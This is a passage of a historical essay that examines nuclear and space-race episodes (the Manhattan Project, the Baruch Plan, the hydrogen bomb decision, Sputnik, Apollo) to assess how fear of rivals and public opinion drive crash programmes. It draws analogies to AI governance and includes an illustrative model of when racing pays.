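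The Manhattan Project is now a common model for crash programmes, including proposed ones for AI. It cost $1.889 billion, which Zaidi and Dafoe put at about $48 billion in 2011 dollars, adjusting by the pay of production workers. At its peak in 1944 it employed around 125,000 people, mainly at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Popular enthusiasm played no part in this mobilisation, because the project was secret. Most of the workforce did not know what they were making, since Groves allowed people to learn only what their own jobs required. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

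Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir written four decades later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed at first. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, quotes his explanation that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its project long before, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

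Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test and three before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rotblat's colleagues had given him several reasons for staying, most commonly curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Not all of those who stayed wanted the bomb dropped on a city. Graham reports an informal poll at the project's Chicago laboratory in which only 15 per cent favoured using it in whatever way would make Japan surrender, while most of the rest wanted some kind of demonstration first.

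Fear of Germany explains the start of the Manhattan Project much better than its continuation. Germany's defeat removed only one of several reasons to continue. By 1945 the US government had spent almost $2 billion on the project, it was still fighting Japan, and at least one of its generals was already thinking about the Soviet Union.

### Why Hiroshima led to a plan for restraint

After the war the United States was the only country with the bomb, and Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. With no rival close behind, American leaders could at least discuss giving up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe other conditions that made this radical idea respectable. Many people expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in any future major war. The war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already founding the United Nations, and atomic scientists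 had organised an effective lobby.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study international control. To work out an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led its consultants. The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries.

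The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would start far ahead if the agreement broke down. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped, wrongly, would be hard to turn into a bomb. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages and could go on making bombs in the meantime.

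Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose largely because Congress trusted him, presented a tougher version in June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission (Williams, 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, mining and refining would stay with private companies, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The plan denied permanent members of the UN Security Council a veto over atomic matters. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have revealed little in return. Zaidi and Dafoe compare this to a hidden American veto, because Washington could have taken the information and then backed out.

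Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. American officials would not disarm so early, and Baruch's main objection was to the veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be war, with or without a vote.

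Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan were more substantial. The United States could keep building bombs until almost the end of the process, inspectors would discover the sites an attacker would most want to find, and America's allies dominated the United Nations. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, partly agreed. He complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the United States wanted to see both before committing itself. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended any real chance of agreement.

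*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from this history, cites a study that attributes the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. The suspicion was reasonable, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Hiroshima had led Stalin to speed up his bomb project. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

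Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved international control. In their view, the deepest problem was that Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal danger. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

American opinion was divided, and individuals often held conflicting views. Graham reviewed 131 poll questions and found that more than 70 per cent of the public initially supported international control in principle. Early in 1946 a majority would have accepted it even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy its stockpile. Yet in September 1945 about 70 per cent did not want to share the "secret" of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The share of Americans who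 expected the Soviet Union to cooperate also fell, from an average of 48 per cent in the last three years of the war to 37 per cent from October 1945 to the end of 1946 and 22 per cent from 1947 to 1949.

The people who gave these answers showed little panic. Eberhart (1947) reported interviews from the summer of 1946 in which half the respondents were not at all worried about the bomb and only a quarter admitted that they were. One respondent knew that it could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." A third of the public could not explain what the United Nations was for. The dread that led to the Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have come mainly from scientists and officials.

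Graham nevertheless gives the public much of the credit for getting negotiations started, along with pressure from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee. Most of Truman's cabinet had opposed the idea. But public support could not make the negotiators want an agreement. Baruch refused to break off negotiations early, partly to prepare Americans for the talks to fail. He told a colleague that they must continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have".

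Some people who feared a Soviet bomb wanted to prevent it by force. Several air force generals, including Curtis LeMay, argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the public's weariness of war as one reason the United States did not attack. Here the public probably did restrain the government, though people feared any new war, whether or not it was fought with atomic weapons.

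### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American scientists found traces of the explosion in air samples, and Truman announced the test on 23 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Attention in Washington soon turned to the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite nuclear fusion. Designers could make it as large as they liked by adding more fuel.

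At the end of October 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, although the committee thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members wrote that a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing ones might become "a weapon of genocide", and that nobody should ever produce it.

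The six also wrote that an American programme would not deter Moscow from building a hydrogen bomb, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They believed the pledge could be useful even without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

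None of the eight proposed disarming. The same report recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and studies of how to produce more bomb material. If Truman had taken all of its advice, some money and talent would have moved from the hydrogen bomb to other nuclear weapons.

The atomic energy commissioners disagreed and passed the question to Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned much as Groves had, and called it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three principal advisers on the matter for about seven minutes. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. In public, he cited his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen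 Bomb* (1950). He promised that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

This is strong evidence that fear of a rival accelerates development. The government's own experts had plainly described the horror of the weapon, but a single question about the Russians seems to have outweighed what they said. That fear does not explain all of the American build-up, however, which had begun before anyone in Washington knew of the Soviet test. The number of atomic bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

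Truman's decision is still disputed. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet weapon and caught up without serious danger. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in 1953 and a weapon similar in design to the American one in 1955.

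Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account makes it unlikely that restraint would have stopped the Soviet bomb, but it does not refute York's argument that the United States could safely have come second for a while.

### Public opinion and secrecy

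The decision to build the atomic bomb was secret, so the public could not have influenced it. The hydrogen bomb was also secret until November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned it on television and newspapers took up the story. On the eve of Truman's decision, Time reported that the people watching him seemed remarkably united in wanting the bomb built. It quoted the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey, who was unhappy about the weapon but said, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race."

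Some opinion-makers disagreed, including the editors of The Nation, but they lacked the best evidence for their side. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, yet its report stayed secret until 1974. Americans who read that the Russians might get the hydrogen bomb first could not also read why eight of the government's own advisers thought this would matter less than it seemed.

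Polls from these months show majority support for negotiations on atomic weapons, and do not show strong public demand for bigger bombs. Graham finds that between 60 and 70 per cent of Americans supported negotiations in October 1949, just after the news of the Soviet test. A similar share would have stopped making atomic bombs to obtain international control. A majority still wanted talks in June 1950. But none of these questions concerned the hydrogen bomb, and people could consistently want both negotiations and the new weapon, as Truman said he did.

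Graham also argues that officials wrongly expected the Soviet test to cause public hysteria, and that this mistake was a major reason for building the hydrogen bomb and enlarging the stockpile. If so, a false belief about the public helped speed up the arms race, while Dulles's belief about world opinion held back nuclear use a few years later. It is hard to say how much the mistake mattered, because the military rivalry alone could explain what Truman did.

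Secrecy favoured acceleration in another way. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a Joint Chiefs report which warned that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of future war on democratic peoples while the populations of police states remained unaware of them. The officers who wrote it, whose organisation controlled much of the information, evidently believed that public fear of the weapon would restrain the government.

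### An illustration: when does it pay to race?

Truman's advisers were really disagreeing about a few quantities, which a simple rule can make explicit. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A state races when:

(chance the rival wins if it holds back) × (loss from coming second) > (added chance of disaster from racing) × (loss from disaster)

Suppose a state thinks its rival has an even chance of winning if the state holds back, and puts the loss from coming second at 100. Racing adds a 5 per cent chance of a disaster four times as bad.

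| Situation | Expected loss from holding back | Expected loss from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | Hold back |
| Reliable verification | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Hold back |
| Reliable verification that exposes secrets | 0.1 × 100 + 15 = 25 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Race |

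With the starting values, the state races even though it thinks disaster would be far worse than defeat. It holds back once the added chance of disaster passes 12.5 per cent. Verification can also make holding back the better choice. If inspectors or instruments would reveal cheating early enough for the state to respond, the rival's chance of winning falls, here from 0.5 to 0.1. Fermi and Rabi hoped that detecting Soviet tests would have this effect. The last row adds a penalty of 15 because inspection reveals military secrets, which is roughly how the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan.

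The rule also shows why dread of a weapon may not restrain anyone. If a weapon becomes twice as terrible, the loss from coming second and the loss from disaster may both double, and the comparison between them does not change. Describing the hydrogen bomb as a weapon of genocide could therefore strengthen both sides of the argument. The committee needed to persuade Truman either that racing was itself dangerous or that coming second was tolerable, and it tried to show the latter by pointing to the stock of atomic bombs.

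In a real race, the rival is making the same calculation, so each state's preparations raise the other's estimate of the danger. The rule also includes only the losses that a state cares about, although a nuclear disaster would harm many countries that had no part in the decision.

### When the rival is not really racing

A government can think racing is sensible only because it has misjudged its rival. In the starting case above, the state races if it puts the rival's chance of winning at 0.5, but it would hold back if it knew the true figure was 0.1. Critics of the view that fear of a rival justifies haste often cite the German bomb.

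German scientists began work on uranium for the army in September 1939, a few weeks before Roosevelt's committee first met. Early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the research back to civilian institutes. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reviewed the work that June and gave it only modest support. The German project cost perhaps a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, and its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the American project. American investigators did not find convincing proof of this until November 1944, among papers they captured in Strasbourg.

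The mistake was understandable. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a supply of uranium, and the consequences of a Nazi bomb would have been appalling. Even a small chance of one might have justified the American programme in 1942. How long the mistake lasted is harder to defend. American intelligence on the German project was poor for most of the war, and by the time better information arrived, the programme had enough other purposes to continue.

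Officials later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's estimate of twenty years prevailed, partly because he controlled the secret information and could dismiss critics as ignorant of it. The public, however, overestimated Soviet progress. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans thought that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, almost two years before its first test.

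Underestimating the Soviets did not slow the race for long. It made American negotiators less willing to compromise in 1946, because they expected to keep their lead for many years, and it made the first Soviet test in 1949 a greater shock. The United States had earlier overestimated Germany, and built the bomb against a rival that had dropped out of the race. The bomb's use on Japan then led Stalin to hurry his own programme, which gave Americans a real nuclear rival to fear.

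## The view that leaders decide and the public is invoked: Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a metal ball 22 inches across with a radio transmitter inside. The satellite was harmless, but it made Americans fear their rival because a rocket strong enough to put it into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year the US government had a new space agency, a costly education law and a larger defence budget. People still call a surprising advance by a foreign competitor, including in AI, a "Sputnik moment".

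The usual explanation is that a frightened public demanded action. The opposing view is that leaders decide and merely invoke the public. Sputnik is a good test of this view because pollsters, journalists and White House note-takers all left records of the same few months.

### The story of national panic

HistoryNet gives the familiar version of the reaction to Sputnik, in which Americans were so despondent that they would believe almost any scare story. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, warned that the Russians would soon drop bombs from space "like kids dropping rocks onto cars from freeway overpasses". John McCormack, a senior House Democrat, spoke of "national extinction".

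Much of the press took the same position. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, found that within 48 hours American newspapers were treating the satellite as proof that Soviet missiles were superior. Robert Hotz, editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week, demanded a congressional investigation. But Wilkinson also found readers who wrote in to defend President Dwight Eisenhower or complain that his critics were unfair, and concluded that the media did much to create the crisis.

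Eisenhower tried to calm the public but did it badly. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but admitted that he wished the country were further ahead with missiles. Many journalists took his calm for complacency. His approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, though the economy was also weak and he had sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas.

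### What the polls found

A year after the launch, Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, presented the available surveys to a Washington seminar on how Americans react to crises. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records what he said. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 per cent believed that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union.

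Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised by Sputnik's launch. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half considered it a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65 per cent thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

Some of this confidence came from not knowing much. In Baltimore, 60 per cent of people had heard of earth satellites before the launch, but only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what they were, and weeks of newspaper coverage hardly changed either figure. When pollsters asked how the Russians had managed it, 54 per cent had no idea and 25 per cent said that the Russians tried harder. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that the typical response was a grin and a joke. In nearby Milwaukee, one newspaper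 put the story on page three. The Space Review's *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* notes that the city's baseball team was playing in the World Series at the time.

Michael divided Americans into policy-makers, "issue-makers" in the media and elsewhere, and the public. He thought the first two groups had assumed that the public was far more aroused than it was. If there was any trauma, he said, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

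*Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on Eisenhower, also supports him. It describes a survey by the pollster Claude Robinson in which 95 per cent of Americans had heard of Sputnik but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80 per cent believed that their country was at least even or would soon catch up. The two reports may describe the same interviews, so they may not be independent. Robinson had founded the Opinion Research Corporation, and his 80 per cent is very close to the sum of its 36 and 46 per cent.

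The polls rule out mass panic in October, but they do not show that people were indifferent. Nearly half of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample thought the country was behind, and Michael reported no direct question about fear. Robinson's interviews took place in the days after the launch, with some additions after the first American satellite went up at the end of January. In between, the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. Public worry may have peaked in those weeks, which the surveys cover least.

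### Who made the crisis

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) that the vast majority of Americans did not panic. He attributes the crisis to "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists. Some sincerely believed the country was in danger, and others saw that a popular president had become vulnerable. Newspapers had a commercial reason to print bad news, while scientists and defence companies could expect more research money.

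The order of events fits this account well. *One Small Ball in the Air*, a NASA history, says the furore took several days to build, as opinion-makers worked out what the satellite meant for national security. But according to one of Johnson's aides, he began planning a Senate inquiry into American satellites and missiles on the night of the launch. That was before he could have learned from polls or newspapers that voters were worried, though he may have guessed that they would be.

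Some of the critics had also changed their minds recently. Time reported that Johnson had been calling for economy only that summer. *Defense*, another Time report, pointed out that the Congress now accusing Eisenhower of skimping had just cut the defence budget by about $2 billion, despite his public pleas.

Some self-interested complaints had merit. Wernher von Braun, who directed the army's missile agency, was with the incoming defence secretary when news of Sputnik arrived, and begged for permission to launch a satellite within sixty days. In September 1956 one of his agency's rockets had climbed 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite, but the government had warned him beforehand not to put one in the nose cone. A deputy defence secretary told Eisenhower that the army could have beaten the Russians by a year or more.

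Officials also had foreign opinion to consider. Two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered severely and that allies were worried about a shift in the military balance. A government could reasonably care about this even if voters at home were more interested in other things.

In an older interpretation, *The Sputnik Challenge*, the historian Robert Divine accepts that the public was alarmed. He thought Eisenhower was right to refuse drastic measures but failed to convince Americans that they were safe. Mieczkowski agrees that Eisenhower communicated poorly but disagrees with Divine about whom he failed to convince. The surveys from October 1957 fit Mieczkowski's view better.

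### The public that Eisenhower thought he faced

Even if politicians and journalists made the crisis, public opinion influenced what the government did, according to the best archival study of the question, *Public opinion and external threats* (Payne, 1994). The study used declassified records to test a common assumption among "realists", the scholars who explain states' actions by their search for security, that leaders manipulate opinion on foreign affairs and do not follow it. Sputnik looked like an ideal opportunity for manipulation, since a president who wanted more weapons could have used the scare to get them.

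Eisenhower did not want more weapons. In the U.S. State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, he complained to congressional leaders about falling behind in "a contest which we never considered a contest". He also warned them that a country could afford almost anything for one year, but that this effort might have to last thirty or forty. Payne found that Eisenhower was much less concerned about Soviet actions than the public, yet substantially changed many defence programmes to meet what he saw as public demands. Eisenhower privately acknowledged that at least two-thirds of one spending supplement went to meet public fears rather than real security needs.

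Eisenhower may have meant the supplement he sent to Congress on 7 January 1958. The N.Z. Press Association's *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles* reported that he wanted $1.26 billion in new money and permission to move another $110 million from other programmes. Two-thirds of the new money would be $840 million.

In public, Eisenhower's emphasis was different. In the Eisenhower Library's *1958 State of the Union* (1958), he did promise measures to give Americans confidence in their own security. But four days later, in *Annual Budget Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) said that Soviet progress in missiles compelled the increases. He thus blamed the Soviets in public and Americans' fears in private. Politicians usually do the reverse, which makes his private remark more credible.

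Payne and Mieczkowski seem to contradict each other, since Payne describes a president yielding to public fear and Mieczkowski finds little such fear. Both can be right if Eisenhower misjudged the public. On 7 November he told the National Security Council he had been informed that day that "fear had pervaded the population", and he later wrote of a wave of near-hysteria. The surveys show that voters were somewhat more worried than Eisenhower, who had secret intelligence to reassure him, but much less worried than the newspapers claimed.

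Michael's account of Washington suggests how the mistake happened. Newspapers and politicians announced that the nation was alarmed, and officials judged public opinion by the amount of coverage. The officials' responses then gave the newspapers more to report. Letters were also a poor guide to opinion. Raymond Bauer, the seminar's other speaker, had studied the trade debates of the time and reported that 90 per cent of the mail to Congress on trade favoured protection, although polls found majority support for the law allowing lower tariffs.

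Graham found the same kind of error after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. In both cases, a belief about the public helped speed up weapons programmes.

Payne's evidence could also mean that Eisenhower offered some money to placate senators, since Congress could have voted for far more than he wanted. He disliked the spending, so he had a motive to present the senators' demands as the public's and blame the public for it. On this reading, the pressure came from other politicians, and ordinary voters mattered only because those politicians claimed to speak for them. It is hard to distinguish pressure from Congress from pressure from the public, because a president facing a hostile Congress sees public opinion largely through what its members say.

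On either reading, the simple version of the view that leaders decide and invoke the public is only half right. Johnson, Symington and the newspapers did invoke a frightened public. But Eisenhower, who had to decide, gave way to that public and approved spending he thought the country did not need, rather than using public fear as a pretext for what he already wanted.

### What followed, and what was already planned

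Many of the measures that people credit to Sputnik had begun earlier. The table draws mainly on *Sputnik and the Race for Space*.

| Programme | Before October 1957 | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| First US satellite | The navy's Vanguard project planned a launch in spring 1958 | Army rocket put up Explorer on 31 January 1958; Vanguard succeeded in March |
| Missiles | Spending had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 | Faster development, within a rise of about $2 billion in the defence budget |
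| Science teaching | Officials were already turning towards a mathematics and science bill | National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower proposed at $1.6 billion over four years |
| Spy satellites | The air force was already developing one | Work continued |
| Civilian space agency | None | NASA, created in July 1958 |

The rise in defence spending was about 4 per cent of US military spending in 1960, and roughly equal to the cut Congress had made just before the launch. Eisenhower's critics wanted much more. In April 1957 he had appointed a panel, the Gaither Committee, to study a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. The committee went well beyond this and recommended spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years, with 600 intercontinental missiles in the first deployment instead of 80. Its report reached the National Security Council a month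 after Sputnik. Because the committee had begun work before the launch, Sputnik better explains how the report was received than why it was written.

The education law owed less to Sputnik than its name suggests. Eisenhower had twice failed to get money for new classrooms through Congress, where the bills became entangled with desegregation. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that the two had therefore decided before the launch to concentrate on mathematics and science. Sputnik then made the bill much easier to pass, although the House of Representatives replaced its scholarships with loans. The law is also the measure that best matches what people told pollsters. In Robinson's survey, 69 per cent blamed weaknesses in science education for the country's lag in missiles, and 39 per cent blamed a lack of leadership from Eisenhower.

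NASA is the clearest example of something Sputnik caused. In February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, and told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Meanwhile, senators were proposing to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department, and Johnson had set up a space committee that he chaired. James Killian, whom Eisenhower had appointed as his science adviser after Sputnik, persuaded him to build a civilian agency out of an aeronautics committee that dated from 1915. NASA, which later ran the Apollo Moon landings, came out of this contest among politicians and advisers, and nothing in the surveys Michael described suggests that voters were asking for a civilian space agency.

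Some of Eisenhower's plans benefited from the Soviet launch. He wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union, and his officials worried that other countries would object to spacecraft passing over their territory. Sputnik crossed many borders and no government protested. Eisenhower's deputy defence secretary told him that the Russians had "done us a good turn". Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that historians have been wrong to judge Eisenhower's space policy only as a response to Sputnik. The spy satellites support this argument, but NASA fits it less well.

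### The missile gap

The most lasting product of the alarm was the claim, which turned out to be false, that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, said the day after the launch that Sputnik was further proof of communist superiority in missiles. The Gaither report assumed that the Soviet Union was already ahead and warned that by 1959 its missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In December the Washington Post published a summary of the report, describing the country as in the gravest danger in its history. Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

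Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, and the photographs showed missiles in early testing but no preparations to deploy them. Soviet engineers had built such a powerful rocket partly because they could not make their warheads and instruments light enough for a smaller one. The Soviet Union deployed only four weapons based on the type of rocket that launched Sputnik. Killian reported in December 1957 that American progress was impressive and that the United States was probably behind only because it had started later.

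Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised Eisenhower to tell the public about the U-2. Eisenhower refused because publicity would have endangered the flights. Voters and most of Congress therefore had to choose between a president who said all was well but didn't give his reasons and critics who had an alarming report. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped the critics by boasting about his missiles. As in the hydrogen bomb debate, the public couldn't see the best evidence against haste because it was secret.

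Some people sincerely believed in the missile gap. The planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and Wilkinson cites a 1981 study that traced the debate partly to real uncertainty within the intelligence agencies about Soviet plans. John F. Kennedy used the claim in his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but the claim persisted, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. American planners had other reasons for wanting them, so the false claim does not explain the whole force, but it made a large one politically easy to justify.

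### Opinion and military spending over the long run

One episode cannot show how much the public usually influences arms budgets. In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, Hartley and Russett (1992) used surveys to measure how Americans as a whole felt about military spending, and compared changes in opinion with changes in actual spending. A simple comparison could mislead, because news of a Soviet build-up might lead voters and officials separately to want more weapons. Hartley and Russett therefore controlled for other influences, including Soviet military spending, the gap between US and Soviet spending, the federal deficit and how hostile or cooperative the Soviet Union was.

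Changes in public opinion consistently affected changes in military spending. The effect was smaller than that of Soviet military spending or the gap between the two countries, but larger than that of the deficit or of Soviet behaviour. Hartley and Russett also tested whether the government was systematically manipulating opinion and found no evidence that it was. That result counts against the strongest form of the view that leaders decide and merely invoke the public. It does not rule out a case like Sputnik, in which journalists and opposition politicians shape what a president believes about the public.

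The best evidence of public opinion's effect in dollars comes from the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared how members of Congress voted on the defence budget in 1981 with what their constituents had told pollsters during the 1980 election campaign. He estimated that public demand had added almost $17 billion, or about 10 per cent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982. That is a much larger share than the increase after Sputnik, and it came when the public did want more defence spending. In 1980, Americans who wanted more outnumbered those who wanted less by about 47 percentage points.

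These studies provide little direct evidence about Sputnik, because for several years between 1953 and 1965 no pollster asked a comparable question. Defence spending also does not always follow public opinion. Brauer, in *Public opinion*, examined a model that predicted changes in defence spending from the polls alone and found that it often got the direction wrong after 1986. By 1982 slightly more Americans wanted to cut defence spending than to raise it. Growth slowed after that year, but spending kept rising faster than inflation until 1987, so it responded much more slowly to the public's wish for cuts than it had to the earlier wish for increases.

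## The view that national projects unite people: Apollo and two projects that were stopped

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first person into space six weeks earlier, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed soon afterwards. In July 1969 more than half of Americans, and about a fifth of the world, watched live on television as Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon. Politicians still call for a "moonshot" when they want a country to unite behind a technology.

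The argument for such projects is that a worried public needs something to work towards. After Sputnik, Americans who feared Soviet technology could do little about it. Apollo gave them a goal they could see in the sky, a deadline by which to judge it and, for several hundred thousand of them, a job. It also appealed to people with no particular interest in science. In a 1971 episode of the television comedy *All in the Family*, the bigoted Archie Bunker boasts that his copy of the Apollo 14 badge represents what sets America apart from other countries.

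In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003), a historian at the National Air and Space Museum, recounts the legend of a country united behind Apollo but considers it misleading. He compared it with the polls and found that most Americans had been lukewarm.

### How NASA organised Apollo

Kennedy's reasons for Apollo had little to do with exploration. On 21 November 1962, in a private meeting captured by a White House recorder, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that everything the agency did should help it reach the Moon before the Russians. Otherwise, he said, the government should not be spending so much, because "I am not that interested in space". Launius concludes that Kennedy would never have committed to Apollo without the Cold War crises of the time.

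Webb expected the sense of crisis to fade. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he had little success in trying to commit the president and Congress to long-term funding, and prepared for cuts instead. NASA had first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion by the end of the decade. In 1963 Webb presented a projection of more than $35 billion for the agency, so that NASA could still reach the Moon if Congress refused part of it.

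NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965. American Spacecraft puts the 1965 budget at 5.3 per cent of federal spending, while Launius gave 4.3 per cent in an interview for Hsu's *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. Apollo's own costs grew from about $300 million in fiscal year 1961 to $3.2 billion in 1965, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*.

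NASA spent between 80 and 90 per cent of its money on contracts with outside suppliers, mainly companies and universities. Its own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, but its contractors' workforce on the programme grew tenfold, from 36,500 to 376,700 in 1965. Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and IBM held the main contracts for the Saturn V rocket, and more than 250 subcontractors supplied parts, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. NASA also built a centre for astronauts and mission control near Houston and a rocket test site in Mississippi, and greatly enlarged its launch site in Florida.

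Hiring existing companies was the quickest way to find skilled people, and Webb also used the contracts to build a powerful group of supporters. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he recalls a senior executive asking whether politics would influence the awards. Webb did not rule this out, replying that NASA would consider "every factor that we should take into account as responsible government officials".

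Work on Apollo was widely spread but directly involved only a small share of Americans. At the peak, NASA and its contractors employed about 410,000 people on the programme, or roughly one American worker in 180. Almost everyone else took part only by paying taxes and watching on television.

### What Americans told pollsters

Launius collected polls on whether the government should pay to send people to the Moon. In the 1960s majorities usually said no, except in October 1965, when more than half were in favour. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 per cent thought the government was spending too much on space. A later review of the polls by The New Atlantis covers attitudes to the race with the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S* gives two results from later decades.

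| Date | Opinion | Share agreeing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | The US should "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon | 26% | The New Atlantis |
| 1965 | Reaching the Moon before Russia is one of the government's top three priorities | 4% | The New Atlantis |
| 1967 | It is important to reach the Moon before Russia | 33% | The New Atlantis |
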